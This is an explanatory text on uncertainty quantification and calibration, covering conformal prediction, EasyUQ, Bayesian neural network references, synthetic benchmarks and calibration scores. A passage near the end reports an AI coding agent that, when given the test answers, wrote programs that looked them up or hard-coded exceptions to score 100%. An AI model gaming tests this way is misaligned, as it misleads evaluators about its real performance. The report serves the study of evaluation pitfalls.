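Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, guarantees how often a range contains the true value, without measuring distance. The guarantee holds however bad the underlying model is.

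Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay, and wants ranges that contain the actual stay 90% of the time. It takes 19 patients it did not use for training, predicts each one's stay and records the size of each error. It then finds the 18th smallest error. If that is 3 days, the range for every new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 3 days.

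The 18th smallest error is chosen to give a 90% chance that the new error is no larger. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors. It is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original errors if its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20.

In general, let n be the number of held-out cases and 1 − α the desired coverage. The half-width q is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. If the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then

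1 − α ≤ Pr(the range contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are exactly equal. For classification, the method works the same way but returns the set of labels to which the model gives enough probability.

The formula also shows when there is too little data. For 99% coverage with 19 cases, k is 20, but there is no 20th error, so the only range that guarantees 99% coverage is infinitely wide. The hospital would need at least 99 held-out patients to get a finite range.

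The same counting can set a threshold for a nearest-neighbour distance. If the threshold is the 18th smallest of 19 held-out distances, the chance of flagging a new patient from the same population is 10%. This sets the false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar patients the method will flag.

### What coverage leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over every possible group of 19 held-out patients, but a hospital has only one such group. If that group is unlucky, the ranges may cover fewer than 90% of later patients. If the errors vary continuously, the true coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999 held-out patients, the true coverage is between 88% and 92% about 95% of the time.

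The 90% is also an average over patients. Suppose prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 day for the nine in ten patients who are routine and 10 days for the one in ten who are complicated. With plenty of held-out data, the half-width that covers 90% of all patients is 2.3 days. It covers 98% of the routine patients but only 18% of the complicated ones, whom a wrong prediction probably harms most.

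The hospital could divide each error by the model's own estimate of its typical size before sorting, so that complicated cases get wider ranges. If those estimates are right, each group will have about 90% coverage. But the guarantee holds only on average across all cases, so coverage for the complicated cases again depends on the uncertainty estimates that the hospital wanted to check.

It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient, given everything the hospital has measured. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can do this without further assumptions. If the measurements are continuous, a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution of the data must produce ranges with an infinite average width. No two patients have exactly the same measurements, so however much data the hospital collects, it cannot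 rule out that patients exactly like the new one have completely different outcomes from those it has seen. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes would rule this out, and a Gaussian process makes this kind of assumption.

A weaker guarantee is possible for groups. The hospital can calibrate routine and complicated cases separately and guarantee 90% coverage for each group, provided each has at least nine held-out patients. As with multicalibration, someone has to define the groups beforehand.

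The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the held-out ones. For normally distributed errors, a range that covers 90% of cases will cover only 59% if the typical error doubles. The width of the range does not reflect this, because it depends on the old errors. Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that only some methods become more uncertain when the distribution changes. A Gaussian process has wider error bars far from the data, though they may be the wrong width if the kernel is wrong. Basic split conformal prediction has the right coverage for cases like the old ones whatever the model, but its ranges do not widen for unfamiliar cases.

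Coverage also does not show that a model is informative. A model that predicts the same stay for every patient can have 90% coverage, just as a constant forecast can be calibrated. Its ranges will be wider than an informative model's, so evaluators also have to compare widths. Even when coverage is exactly 90%, the errors in the remaining 10% of cases can be any size.

### Isotonic distributional regression and EasyUQ

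Many models return only a single number, and a simple method for attaching probabilities to it is a useful benchmark for more elaborate methods. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that needs only past predictions and outcomes, not the model's inputs. Its basic version has no settings to tune.

EasyUQ is a special case of isotonic distributional regression. It assumes that when the model predicts a higher value, the outcome is at least as likely to exceed any given level. For a model that forecasts temperature, this means the chance of frost (an outcome of 0° or below) never rises as the forecast temperature rises.

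| Forecast | −2° | −1° | 0° | 1° | 2° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −3° | 1° | −1° | 2° | 3° |
| Frost | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Estimated chance of frost | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The chance of frost should not rise as the forecast gets warmer, but there was frost after the forecast of 0° and none after −1°. The method therefore averages the two cases and gives both forecasts a 50% chance of frost. Repeating this for every temperature gives a full probability distribution for each forecast. For forecasts of −1° and 0°, the distribution gives −1° and 1° a probability of one half each.

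On the training data, no other distributions that satisfy the assumption have a better Brier score than EasyUQ's for frost, or for any other yes-or-no event defined by a temperature limit. The same is true of every other proper score for such events, so there is no need to choose how to weight the decision thresholds. It is also true of the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for all possible temperature limits. This makes EasyUQ a demanding benchmark despite its simplicity. If an elaborate method cannot beat EasyUQ applied to the same model's predictions, its uncertainty estimates add nothing to those predictions.

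The five forecasts also show how the method can fail. After a forecast of −2°, it predicts −3° with certainty from one past case. The method therefore needs a large archive. Walz and colleagues illustrate it with 5,114 forecasts of the temperature over a point in Poland, and recommend it for tasks that recur often, such as weather forecasting. A larger archive does not help with forecasts outside its range, because EasyUQ reuses the distribution for the most extreme past forecast. In the example, it would also predict −3° with certainty after a forecast of −20°.

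EasyUQ assumes that low outcomes are never more likely after a higher forecast, which can also be wrong. Suppose that outcomes average 10 with a standard deviation of 1 after one forecast, and 12 with a standard deviation of 5 after a higher one. The chance of an outcome below 7 is 0.1% after the lower forecast and 16% after the higher one. With equal numbers of each forecast, EasyUQ would average the two chances and report 8% for both, which halves the stated risk after the higher forecast, where the risk is greatest. Walz and colleagues reply that the spread usually varies only mildly in practice, and that methods that impose the assumption tend to do better than those that don't, even when it is slightly wrong. This is a good defence of the method's average performance, but it is less reassuring for someone who mainly cares about rare, extreme outcomes.

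EasyUQ also gives zero probability to any value missing from its archive, so its log loss can be infinite. A smoothed version avoids this, but requires the user to choose how much to smooth.

### From a known property to a decision

The clinic from the earlier examples treats anyone whose risk of disease is above 10%. Suppose its model gives a new patient a risk of 2%, and a distance-aware method puts the chance that the patient is of a familiar kind at 60%. The formula from Liu and colleagues then gives

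0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% = 21.2%,

so the clinic treats the patient. Another designer might reasonably prefer to fall back on the overall disease rate of 8%, not on 50%. The result is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.4%, and the clinic sends the patient home.

Both designs behave in simple, predictable ways on unfamiliar inputs, and both are less confident than the original model, but they lead to opposite decisions. Here the fallback of 50% is more cautious, because a missed case does more harm than a needless treatment. If the treatment were a dangerous operation for a mild disease, with a threshold of 30%, a fallback of 50% would lead the clinic to operate on patients it knew almost nothing about, and falling back to the disease rate would be more cautious.

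Conformal prediction would not be enough here, because its 90% coverage guarantee applies to patients like those in the held-out group, and the clinic has reason to doubt that this patient is like them.

A doctor who disagrees with either decision can find the assumption responsible, whether it is the 60%, the fallback or the measure of distance behind them. This is harder with a neural network that reports 99.995%. The assumption may still be wrong, though, and a clinic that relies on a wrong one can do as much harm as one that trusts the network.

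## Experiments in which the true uncertainty is known

A real patient either falls ill or does not, so a single patient's outcome cannot show whether a stated risk of 15% was correct. But an experimenter who invents the rule that sets each patient's risk can compare the stated risk with the true one for every patient, without sorting patients into bins or waiting for outcomes.

A model's uncertainty about which rule generated the data is harder to check, because the right amount depends on which rules remain plausible given the training data. The experimenter therefore starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rules, and draws one rule from it to generate the training data. Applying Bayes' theorem with the same prior then gives the exact posterior, which is the probability of each rule after seeing the data.

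Suppose a box holds one fair coin and one with two heads. The experimenter picks a coin at random and tosses three heads in a row. The probability that the coin has two heads is now 1/(1 + 1/8) = 8/9, so the correct forecast for the next toss is a 17/18 chance of heads, or 94.4%. A learner who forecasts a 100% chance of heads is overconfident, even if the coin turns out to have two heads.

The reference here could be either the truth about this coin, which is 50% or 100%, or the 94.4% that the data support. Experiments of this kind differ in which one they use.

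### A sampling reference for neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights, and its prediction is an average over all the weights that remain plausible. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) set out in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* to build the best approximation they could, however much computation it took, so that others could compare less demanding methods with it.

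They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over a surface that is lower where the weights are more plausible. If the simulation runs long enough, the positions it visits are a fair sample from the posterior. Computing a single position can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so the team spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

All the methods in the comparison that needed less computation gave noticeably different predictions from the reference. Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to it than standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. The reference predicted familiar data better than ensembles did, but it did surprisingly badly when the inputs changed, so a method that matched it perfectly would have had the same weakness.

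The reference may also be inaccurate. Izmailov and colleagues found that separate runs gave similar probabilities for most test images, although some of the weights clearly differed between runs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the published runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The runs agreed on 90% of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% in some sets of corrupted images. Simulated runs resampled from a single run agreed on more than 94% in every set, so the small number of samples does not explain the lower agreement between the published runs. The reference is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where safe decisions most need an accurate reference.

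In 2021 Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues organised a competition to approximate reference predictions of this kind, and *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with methods that need less computation on astronomical images. But even a perfect sample from the posterior gives the right uncertainty only under the network's own prior, and real photographs do not come from that prior.

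### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the data as well. In their Neural Testbed, also from 2021, a randomly generated neural network assigns class probabilities to points on a plane. The method under test trains on a sample of labelled points and then predicts new labels, either one at a time or ten at once. Its score is the KL divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities. Even an ideal learner cannot score zero, because the training data do not fully determine the generating network.

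The table gives results for four methods. The third adds a fixed random function to each member of an ensemble so that their predictions still differ where data are scarce. The fourth draws approximate samples from the posterior.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Divergence, one label | Divergence, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
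| Ensemble with random functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Posterior sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The single network has the best ECE by a small margin but the worst divergence for ten labels. Posterior sampling cuts that divergence by 31%, though it needs orders of magnitude more computation. An ordinary ensemble is hardly better than the single network.

Osband and colleagues also gave the methods a series of choices in which each result provided information for the next. Performance correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single ones. ECE and single-label divergence would therefore have been little help in choosing a method for these decisions.

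The team tuned the methods to reduce the two divergences, not ECE, and the generating network closely resembled the networks being tested. The results held for other widths and types of unit, but all the generators were small neural networks. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) tested another method on the Testbed and called its tasks small-scale and artificial. *Epistemic Neural Networks* used the Testbed to show that adding a small network can improve joint predictions with less computation than a large ensemble.

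### Posterior risk and its three parts

The Testbed penalises a learner for not knowing what the data could not reveal. Wizgall and colleagues proposed a different target in August 2026. They call it posterior risk, and it is the expected loss of a model's prediction, averaged over every function that the data leave plausible under the prior that generated them. For a prediction a with squared error as the loss, the posterior risk at one input is

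σ² + v + (a − m)²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and m and v are the mean and variance of the plausible values of the function.

The first term is unavoidable error, or aleatoric uncertainty. The other two make up epistemic uncertainty. The term v is the spread of the plausible functions, and (a − m)², which the researchers call the deployment gap, is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the best one available from the data.

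Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of 15 days. The data leave two equally plausible averages for such patients, 10 days and 14 days, and individual stays vary around the average with a variance of 4. Then m is 12, v is 4 and the gap is (15 − 12)² = 9. The posterior risk is therefore 4 + 4 + 9 = 17.

Other definitions leave part of this out. Many Bayesian methods report only the spread of their own plausible functions, which here would be 4 at best. A model that is too simple for the data may report much less, because all the functions it can represent are wrong in the same way. Another definition compares the prediction with the one true function. If the true average is 14 days, the excess error is only (15 − 14)² = 1, but the data did not rule out an average of 10 days, which would make it (15 − 10)² = 25. The epistemic part of the posterior risk averages over both possibilities, giving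 (25 + 1)/2 = 13.

### Seventeen methods against posterior risk

Wizgall and colleagues built the benchmark from 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine, concrete and bicycle hire, by replacing the outcomes with artificial ones. They generated these outcomes using functions drawn from three priors: a Gaussian process, a small Bayesian neural network, and a sum of 200 decision trees, which produces flat steps with sudden jumps between them.

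They combined each of these with four patterns of noise: constant, rising in one direction, high in two separate regions, or jumping at a boundary. The training data either covered the whole range of inputs or left out the outermost fifth, so about 20% of the test cases required extrapolation. With ten repetitions, this gave 3,120 tasks.

Only the Gaussian process has a formula for the exact posterior, so the team used long sampling runs for the other two priors. When they checked the results, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time for all three priors. The researchers note that samples that ignored the data could also pass this test, for the same reason that a base-rate forecast is calibrated. They therefore also compared the posterior means with the true functions and found a median correlation of at least 0.94 for every prior.

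They then tested 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs by uncertainty in the true order and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two methods that agreed best with the true rankings for both kinds were a version of SNGP, the distance-aware network, with an added noise estimate, and a variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP). The VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the noise.

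Every method's estimates followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the deployment gap, so the methods mostly missed their own bias. This is a serious omission for safety because a biased model can give consistent, confident answers that are wrong. DEUP, which tries to measure the gap by training a second network to predict the first one's errors, was still one of the two worst methods.

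The team chose each method's settings by log-likelihood on held-out training cases. That score depends on the total predicted variance, so it did not favor settings that split the variance correctly between noise and ignorance. A user who needs to know whether further tests would help therefore cannot rely on a good log-likelihood.

Like AUROC, rank correlation depends only on the order of the estimates, so ranking methods by it does not show which would be safe with a fixed threshold. Wizgall and colleagues chose rank correlation because the scale of the risk depends on a loss that the methods are not given, and because many uses need only the order.

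The benchmark also provides better evidence on whether preserving distances helps. SNGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on a network's features without limiting distortion. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the team added the distortion limit to eight other neural network methods and compared its effect with that of strong weight decay, a common way of restraining a network.

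The limit raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that derive epistemic uncertainty from a single network, while weight decay raised it by at most about half as much. In two of these methods, the estimates of spread improved most where distances were better preserved, as the theory predicts. The limit did not help ensembles or dropout (which switches off random parts of a network), whose estimates come from disagreement between predictions.

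### Data from another prior

An exact Gaussian process, VLGP and SNGP took the top three places for epistemic uncertainty under all three priors. Wizgall and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each prior because the benchmark was built partly from Gaussian processes, which might have explained the success of Gaussian-process methods.

Methods benefited from data that suited them. Tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when trees generated the data and 12.8 otherwise. The Gaussian process family benefited less, with an average rank of 4.0 on data that suited it and 4.6 otherwise. The exact Gaussian process also used the same general kernel throughout, not the one that had generated the data.

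This is good evidence that the lead does not depend on an exactly matching prior, but the three priors are less varied than they seem. A Bayesian neural network with the design used here becomes more like a Gaussian process as it gets wider, and the small version in the benchmark produced smooth functions. Only the trees were very different. The datasets also had 4 to 21 input variables, so the benchmark does not test performance with hundreds or thousands of variables, where distances become less informative.

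### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Wizgall and colleagues used wine data to compare results on the usual substitute task, detecting inputs unlike the training data, with the true uncertainty. They trained each method on white wines and used AUROC to measure how well its epistemic uncertainty separated red wines from new white ones.

Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and a simple distance measure separated them almost perfectly. The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The selected red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity, and a classifier trained on both colours reached an AUROC of 0.954.

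| Score used to detect red wine | All wines | Equally distant wines |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |

With all the wines, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the main benchmark. With equally distant wines, the two rankings were nearly unrelated, and ensembles did best. When a Gaussian process generated the outcomes, the true spread of plausible functions was 1.36 times as high for the selected red wines as for the white ones. The ratio for the ensemble's estimates was similar, at 1.49. VLGP's estimates were nearly the same for both groups (1.05), and SNGP's were lower for the red wines (0.85).

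Yet VLGP and SNGP followed the true uncertainty among the white wines much more closely than the ensemble did. A method can be good at ranking familiar cases or at detecting unfamiliar ones without being good at both, so a hospital might need one method to rank its usual patients and another to notice a new kind of patient.

Even a perfect estimate would not have scored high on this test. In the tasks generated by a Gaussian process, the true spread separated the equally distant wines with an AUROC of 0.643, almost the same as the ensemble's 0.645. Epistemic uncertainty measures what the data leave uncertain about the outcome, and an unfamiliar input can have a fairly predictable outcome. The experiment tested only one change of inputs, and an average of only 134 wines of each colour remained after matching, so it shows that the substitute can fail but not how often it does.

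True aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are related, because noisy outcomes leave more functions plausible. In the benchmark, their average rank correlation was 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty meant only the spread. Some researchers use another substitute, checking whether a method's estimates of the two are unrelated, but a method whose estimates had no correlation would do well on this check and still be wrong.

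### Tests of evidential methods

An evidential network outputs a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over probabilities or over the parameters of a distribution. It needs only one network and one calculation per input, which makes it attractive for systems that must run fast. The theory described earlier implies that no score based on single outcomes can make such a network represent its epistemic uncertainty accurately.

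Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested a range of evidential deep learning methods that predict classes, numbers and counts. They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as how much a model's predictions would vary if it were repeatedly retrained on new samples of data. They concluded that the methods' estimates of this uncertainty are relative, so they might rank inputs by uncertainty, but their size has no fixed meaning.

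For numerical predictions, the fault is visible in the formulas. The network outputs a quantity ν along with the other parameters of its distribution. If T is the total predicted variance, then

aleatoric uncertainty = T × ν/(1 + ν),

epistemic uncertainty = T × 1/(1 + ν).

The other parameters can compensate for a change in ν so that the predicted distribution of outcomes stays exactly the same. With T = 10, ν = 4 gives 8 for noise and 2 for ignorance, while ν = 1/4 gives 2 and 8. Both splits have the same log-likelihood on any data, but a doctor would conclude from the first that another test is probably pointless and from the second that it could be very useful.

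The penalty that designers add to settle the choice of ν makes the problem worse. It multiplies the size of the error by a term that grows with ν, so training pushes ν down wherever outcomes are noisy. The estimate of ignorance then rises where there is only noise. In the 2026 benchmark, the two estimates from one tree-based method of this type had a rank correlation of 1.00, so the second added nothing to the ranking given by the first.

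Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the ignorance reported by evidential methods does not vanish even with unlimited data. They argue that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that the methods succeed at practical tasks despite poor uncertainty estimates. But the evidential network in the wine test detected red wine no better than chance, so this defence does not always hold.

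Wizgall and colleagues tested the evidential approach using rank correlation, a relatively easy test because it ignores the absolute size of the estimates. Their evidential network still scored in the bottom two under every prior.

### Exact probabilities for written cases

These experiments use numbers or points on a plane, but many people now ask language models to judge written cases. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, uses three invented worlds in which a model reads a short memo and gives the probability that a journal or conference will accept a paper, that an AI worker has leaked a secret, or that a company will default on its debts.

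A fixed rule determines each outcome from a set of factors, some of which the memo leaves out. The exact probability of an outcome is the total probability of the hidden states, meaning the possible combinations of values for the missing factors, in which it occurs. The memos use a fixed phrase for each fact, so the text neither loses information nor reveals the answer.

In the leak world, an AI worker stores reports under file names that contain 16 random letters. Half the time, it replaces one of them with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the auditor knows the secret letter and finds it at that position. A worker that leaked the secret always produces a match, while one that did not produces a match by chance one time in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

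1/(1 + 1/26) = 26/27, or 96.3%.

If the auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters and finds one of them, the probability is 26/(26 + 8), or 76.5%. Models are not given the rule and have to infer it from other memos and their outcomes.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with 25 examples each and measured the KL divergence between the models' estimates and the exact probabilities. Eight were language models that write their answers, and eight were decision models, which return a probability directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for papers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for leaks and defaults. More expensive models were not always better, and the cheapest decision model was often good value.

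The team also varied the number of examples given to two models. For papers, as the number of examples increased from 0 to 50, the divergence of Jev, a decision model, fell from 0.248 to 0.203, while that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411.

A simple baseline for these figures is a forecast that ignores the memos and gives every paper the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%. The outcome has an entropy of 0.552 before anyone reads a memo and an average entropy of 0.194 afterwards, so the baseline's divergence is the difference, 0.358. Luna with 50 examples did worse, with an average divergence of 0.411, although its results varied considerably between repetitions.

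### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers can also use known probabilities to find faults in a score. Dai and colleagues calculated an empirical multicalibration error for a forecaster who states the exact probability in every case. This forecaster's true error is zero, but the measured error was positive at every sample size they tried.

The cause is partly the same chance variation that inflates ECE, but its effect is larger here because the multicalibration score is the largest gap among many groups and bins. The researchers used more than 45 groups with ten bins each. If 500 independent gaps vary around zero only by chance, the largest will typically be more than three standard deviations from zero, so an auditor who required a score of zero would reject a perfect forecaster.

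The score was still useful for comparisons. It approached the correct value as the sample grew, and a base-rate forecast scored much worse than a fitted statistical model. The score would be easier to interpret if it were reported alongside the score that the true probabilities would get on a sample of the same size, but that requires knowing the true probabilities.

Estimates of unavoidable error were also unreliable. Two standard methods use the nearest neighbours of each case to estimate the lowest error rate any model could achieve. Their ranges often lay entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. Someone who relied on them could conclude that a model with plenty of room for improvement had almost none.

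Test accuracy can also be misleading. The researchers asked an AI coding agent to write programs that predict the outcomes, and in some trials they gave it a file with the test answers. Some of the resulting programs got every test case right. One of these, in the default world, looked up the answers. Its expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible rule would achieve. Without the file, it got only 83.8% of the test cases right.

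A program for the leak world was harder to catch. It contained the correct rule and the names of eleven files in which the secret letter had appeared by accident. It correctly answered "no leak" for those eleven and scored 100%. But given only the memo, the best answer in each case was "leak", which had a 26/27 chance of being right. Each exception lowers the expected number of correct answers by 26/27 − 1/27, or 0.93. Over 500 cases, the eleven exceptions reduce expected accuracy from 98.2% to 96.2%. Deleting the answer file did not change the program's answers, because the list was already in the program.

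A program written without access to the answers found the best possible rule from 50 memos. It scored 97.8% on the observed outcomes, so a leaderboard based on those outcomes would have ranked it below the other two.

### How far an invented truth applies

The correct answer in these experiments depends on the prior the designer chose. If the box from the first example held 99 fair coins and one with two heads, the correct forecast for a fourth head after three in a row would be 53.7%, not 94.4%, even though the tosses are the same. With real data, nobody knows the correct prior.

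Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a common error they call construct drift, in which researchers calculate uncertainty for one thing and use it to support a claim about another. Treating a high rank in an invented benchmark as proof of safety in a hospital would be an error of this kind. Trivedi and Nord also point out that conclusions from simulations depend on how faithful the simulator is.

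The experimental settings are also simpler than real ones. Wizgall and colleagues give the reference posterior the exact noise level, which a real analyst would have to estimate. Their unfamiliar inputs are the outer fifth of an existing dataset, rather than patients from another country or images from a new scanner. Dai and colleagues chose their rules and probabilities by hand and wrote the memos from templates.

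A poor result can also be misleading. A language model may have learned a good deal about how real reviewers treat papers, and this could make its forecasts worse when an invented formula decides the outcome. The 50 example memos are meant to correct this, but they are not many for a rule with eight factors. Luna's poor forecasts for invented papers are therefore weak evidence about its forecasts for real ones.

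Osband and colleagues argue more modestly that success in a simple artificial test is not very impressive, but failure there may reveal a basic flaw in a method. This argument is most convincing when the cause of the flaw does not depend on the setting. For example, an evidential network can divide the same total uncertainty in different ways without changing its log-likelihood, on real data as well as artificial data. Similarly, a score that takes the largest of hundreds of noisy gaps will penalise true probabilities in a hospital as it does in an artificial test.

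## Tests of complex methods against simple ones on real data

With real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers rank methods by their scores. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that the best score can mean little. Their recalibration method discards everything a classifier indicates about its own uncertainty, yet it had a far lower ECE than the standard methods and left accuracy unchanged.

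The method, called mean replacement, works on any classifier. The evaluator measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out cases and uses that figure as the confidence for every new case. This is the constant forecast again, applied to whether the classifier's answers are right.

Chidambaram and Ge ran their test on a popular image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. To calculate log loss and the Brier score, they divided the leftover probability equally among the 999 categories the classifier had not chosen. Temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, divides a network's class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. The other two standard methods replace stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

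| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Someone who saw only the first two columns would choose mean replacement. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy, ECE and close variants of ECE. They want researchers to always report a proper score, though they do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

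Log loss reveals the trick here partly because the researchers divided the leftover probability equally among the other 999 categories. The constant confidence accounts for only 0.42 of the 1.447, and the equal division accounts for the rest. A version that kept the network's relative probabilities for the other categories could have a lower log loss than the original network. To do so, it would need to give the correct category roughly 21% of the leftover probability when the network was wrong. AUROC is a more direct check because a constant confidence always gets 0.5.

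### Conflicting scores for predicted numbers

Models that predict numbers have no standard calibration score. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared 13 scores on 26 datasets. Because the scores have different scales, the study compared how they ranked the datasets from best to worst calibrated. The rankings often conflicted, and after the same recalibration some scores improved while others worsened. A researcher could therefore try several scores and report the one that makes their model look best.

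Wibbeke and colleagues found two scores the most dependable. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation. It then measures how far the typical error in each bin is from the stated one, as a fraction of the stated one. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) starts from W, the average width of the predicted ranges relative to the spread of the outcomes. If the ranges contain the truth less often than promised, it adds a penalty:

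CWC = W × (1 + e^(−η(C − λ))) if C < λ, and CWC = W otherwise,

where C is the observed coverage, λ the promised coverage and η a constant that the user chooses. Lower is better for both scores.

Even ENCE and CWC can disagree. Suppose a hospital's predictions of how long patients will stay have a typical error of 1 day for half of the patients and 3 days for the other half. One model estimates this error as 2.24 days for everybody, which is correct for the two groups combined. A second model estimates 1.1 and 3.3 days, which is 10% too high for each group. The first model has the better ENCE, at zero compared with 0.09. But if the errors are normally distributed, its 95% ranges cover only 92.8% of patients. The second model's ranges cover 96.9% and are slightly narrower on average, so it has the better CWC, at less than half the first model's. A hospital planning its beds would prefer the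 second model because it distinguishes between the two groups.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues favoured a third score in a smaller comparison in 2024. Conflicting rankings prove that some of the scores are misleading, but even if the scores agreed, that would not prove that using any of them leads to better decisions.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

Even a sound score can be hard to interpret, because an improvement of 0.01 in log loss might be large on one dataset and trivial on another. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) proposed a more concrete unit, the number of separately trained networks that would together do equally well.

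Many methods average several predictions for each input. Let L_m(k) be the log loss of method m when it averages k predictions, and L_D(l) the log loss of a deep ensemble of l networks, both after temperature scaling. The deep ensemble equivalent is

DEE_m(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which L_D(l) ≤ L_m(k),

with straight lines filling in the values between whole numbers.

Suppose a single network has a log loss of 0.80, an ensemble of two has 0.74 and an ensemble of three has 0.71. A method that averages 50 predictions and gets 0.725 is halfway between the two ensembles, so it is equivalent to an ensemble of 2.5 networks. It requires running a network 50 times per image for a result that two or three networks would provide.

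The team trained over 1,000 networks just for the ensembles tested on small photographs, and found that this invented case was fairly typical. Most of the popular methods needed dozens of predictions to match an ensemble of a few separately trained networks. Dropout and other methods that vary a single trained network did worst. Methods that save copies of a network at several points during one long training run did better. On small photographs, they typically needed two to five times less training than an ensemble that performed equally well, but using them could take up to 25 times as much computation. Whether they are efficient overall depends on how often the model is used.

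Several Bayesian methods seemed better than a single ordinary network until the team applied temperature scaling. The ordinary network then matched them in most cases on three of the four network designs that the team tested on small photographs. Much of the complex methods' apparent advantage therefore came from one badly chosen constant in the ordinary network, its temperature.

Another simple method is to crop or flip an image at random several times, run the same network on each version and average the predictions. On ImageNet, one network used this way came surprisingly close to the performance of an ensemble with as many networks as there were versions of the image.

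The unit depends on how well the reference networks were trained, because a poorly trained reference makes every method measured against it look better. In one test, about 70 saved copies from a single run scored as high as 100 separate networks. Copies from one run tend to resemble each other, so they should not outperform an equal number of separate networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspected that the separate networks needed longer training.

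The tests covered only familiar kinds of images, and log loss after temperature scaling had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy. A high ensemble equivalent therefore mostly reflects how well a method classifies, and is little guide to how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Later work has also weakened the case for using ensembles as the unit of comparison. On the Neural Testbed, an ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network at predicting ten labels jointly.

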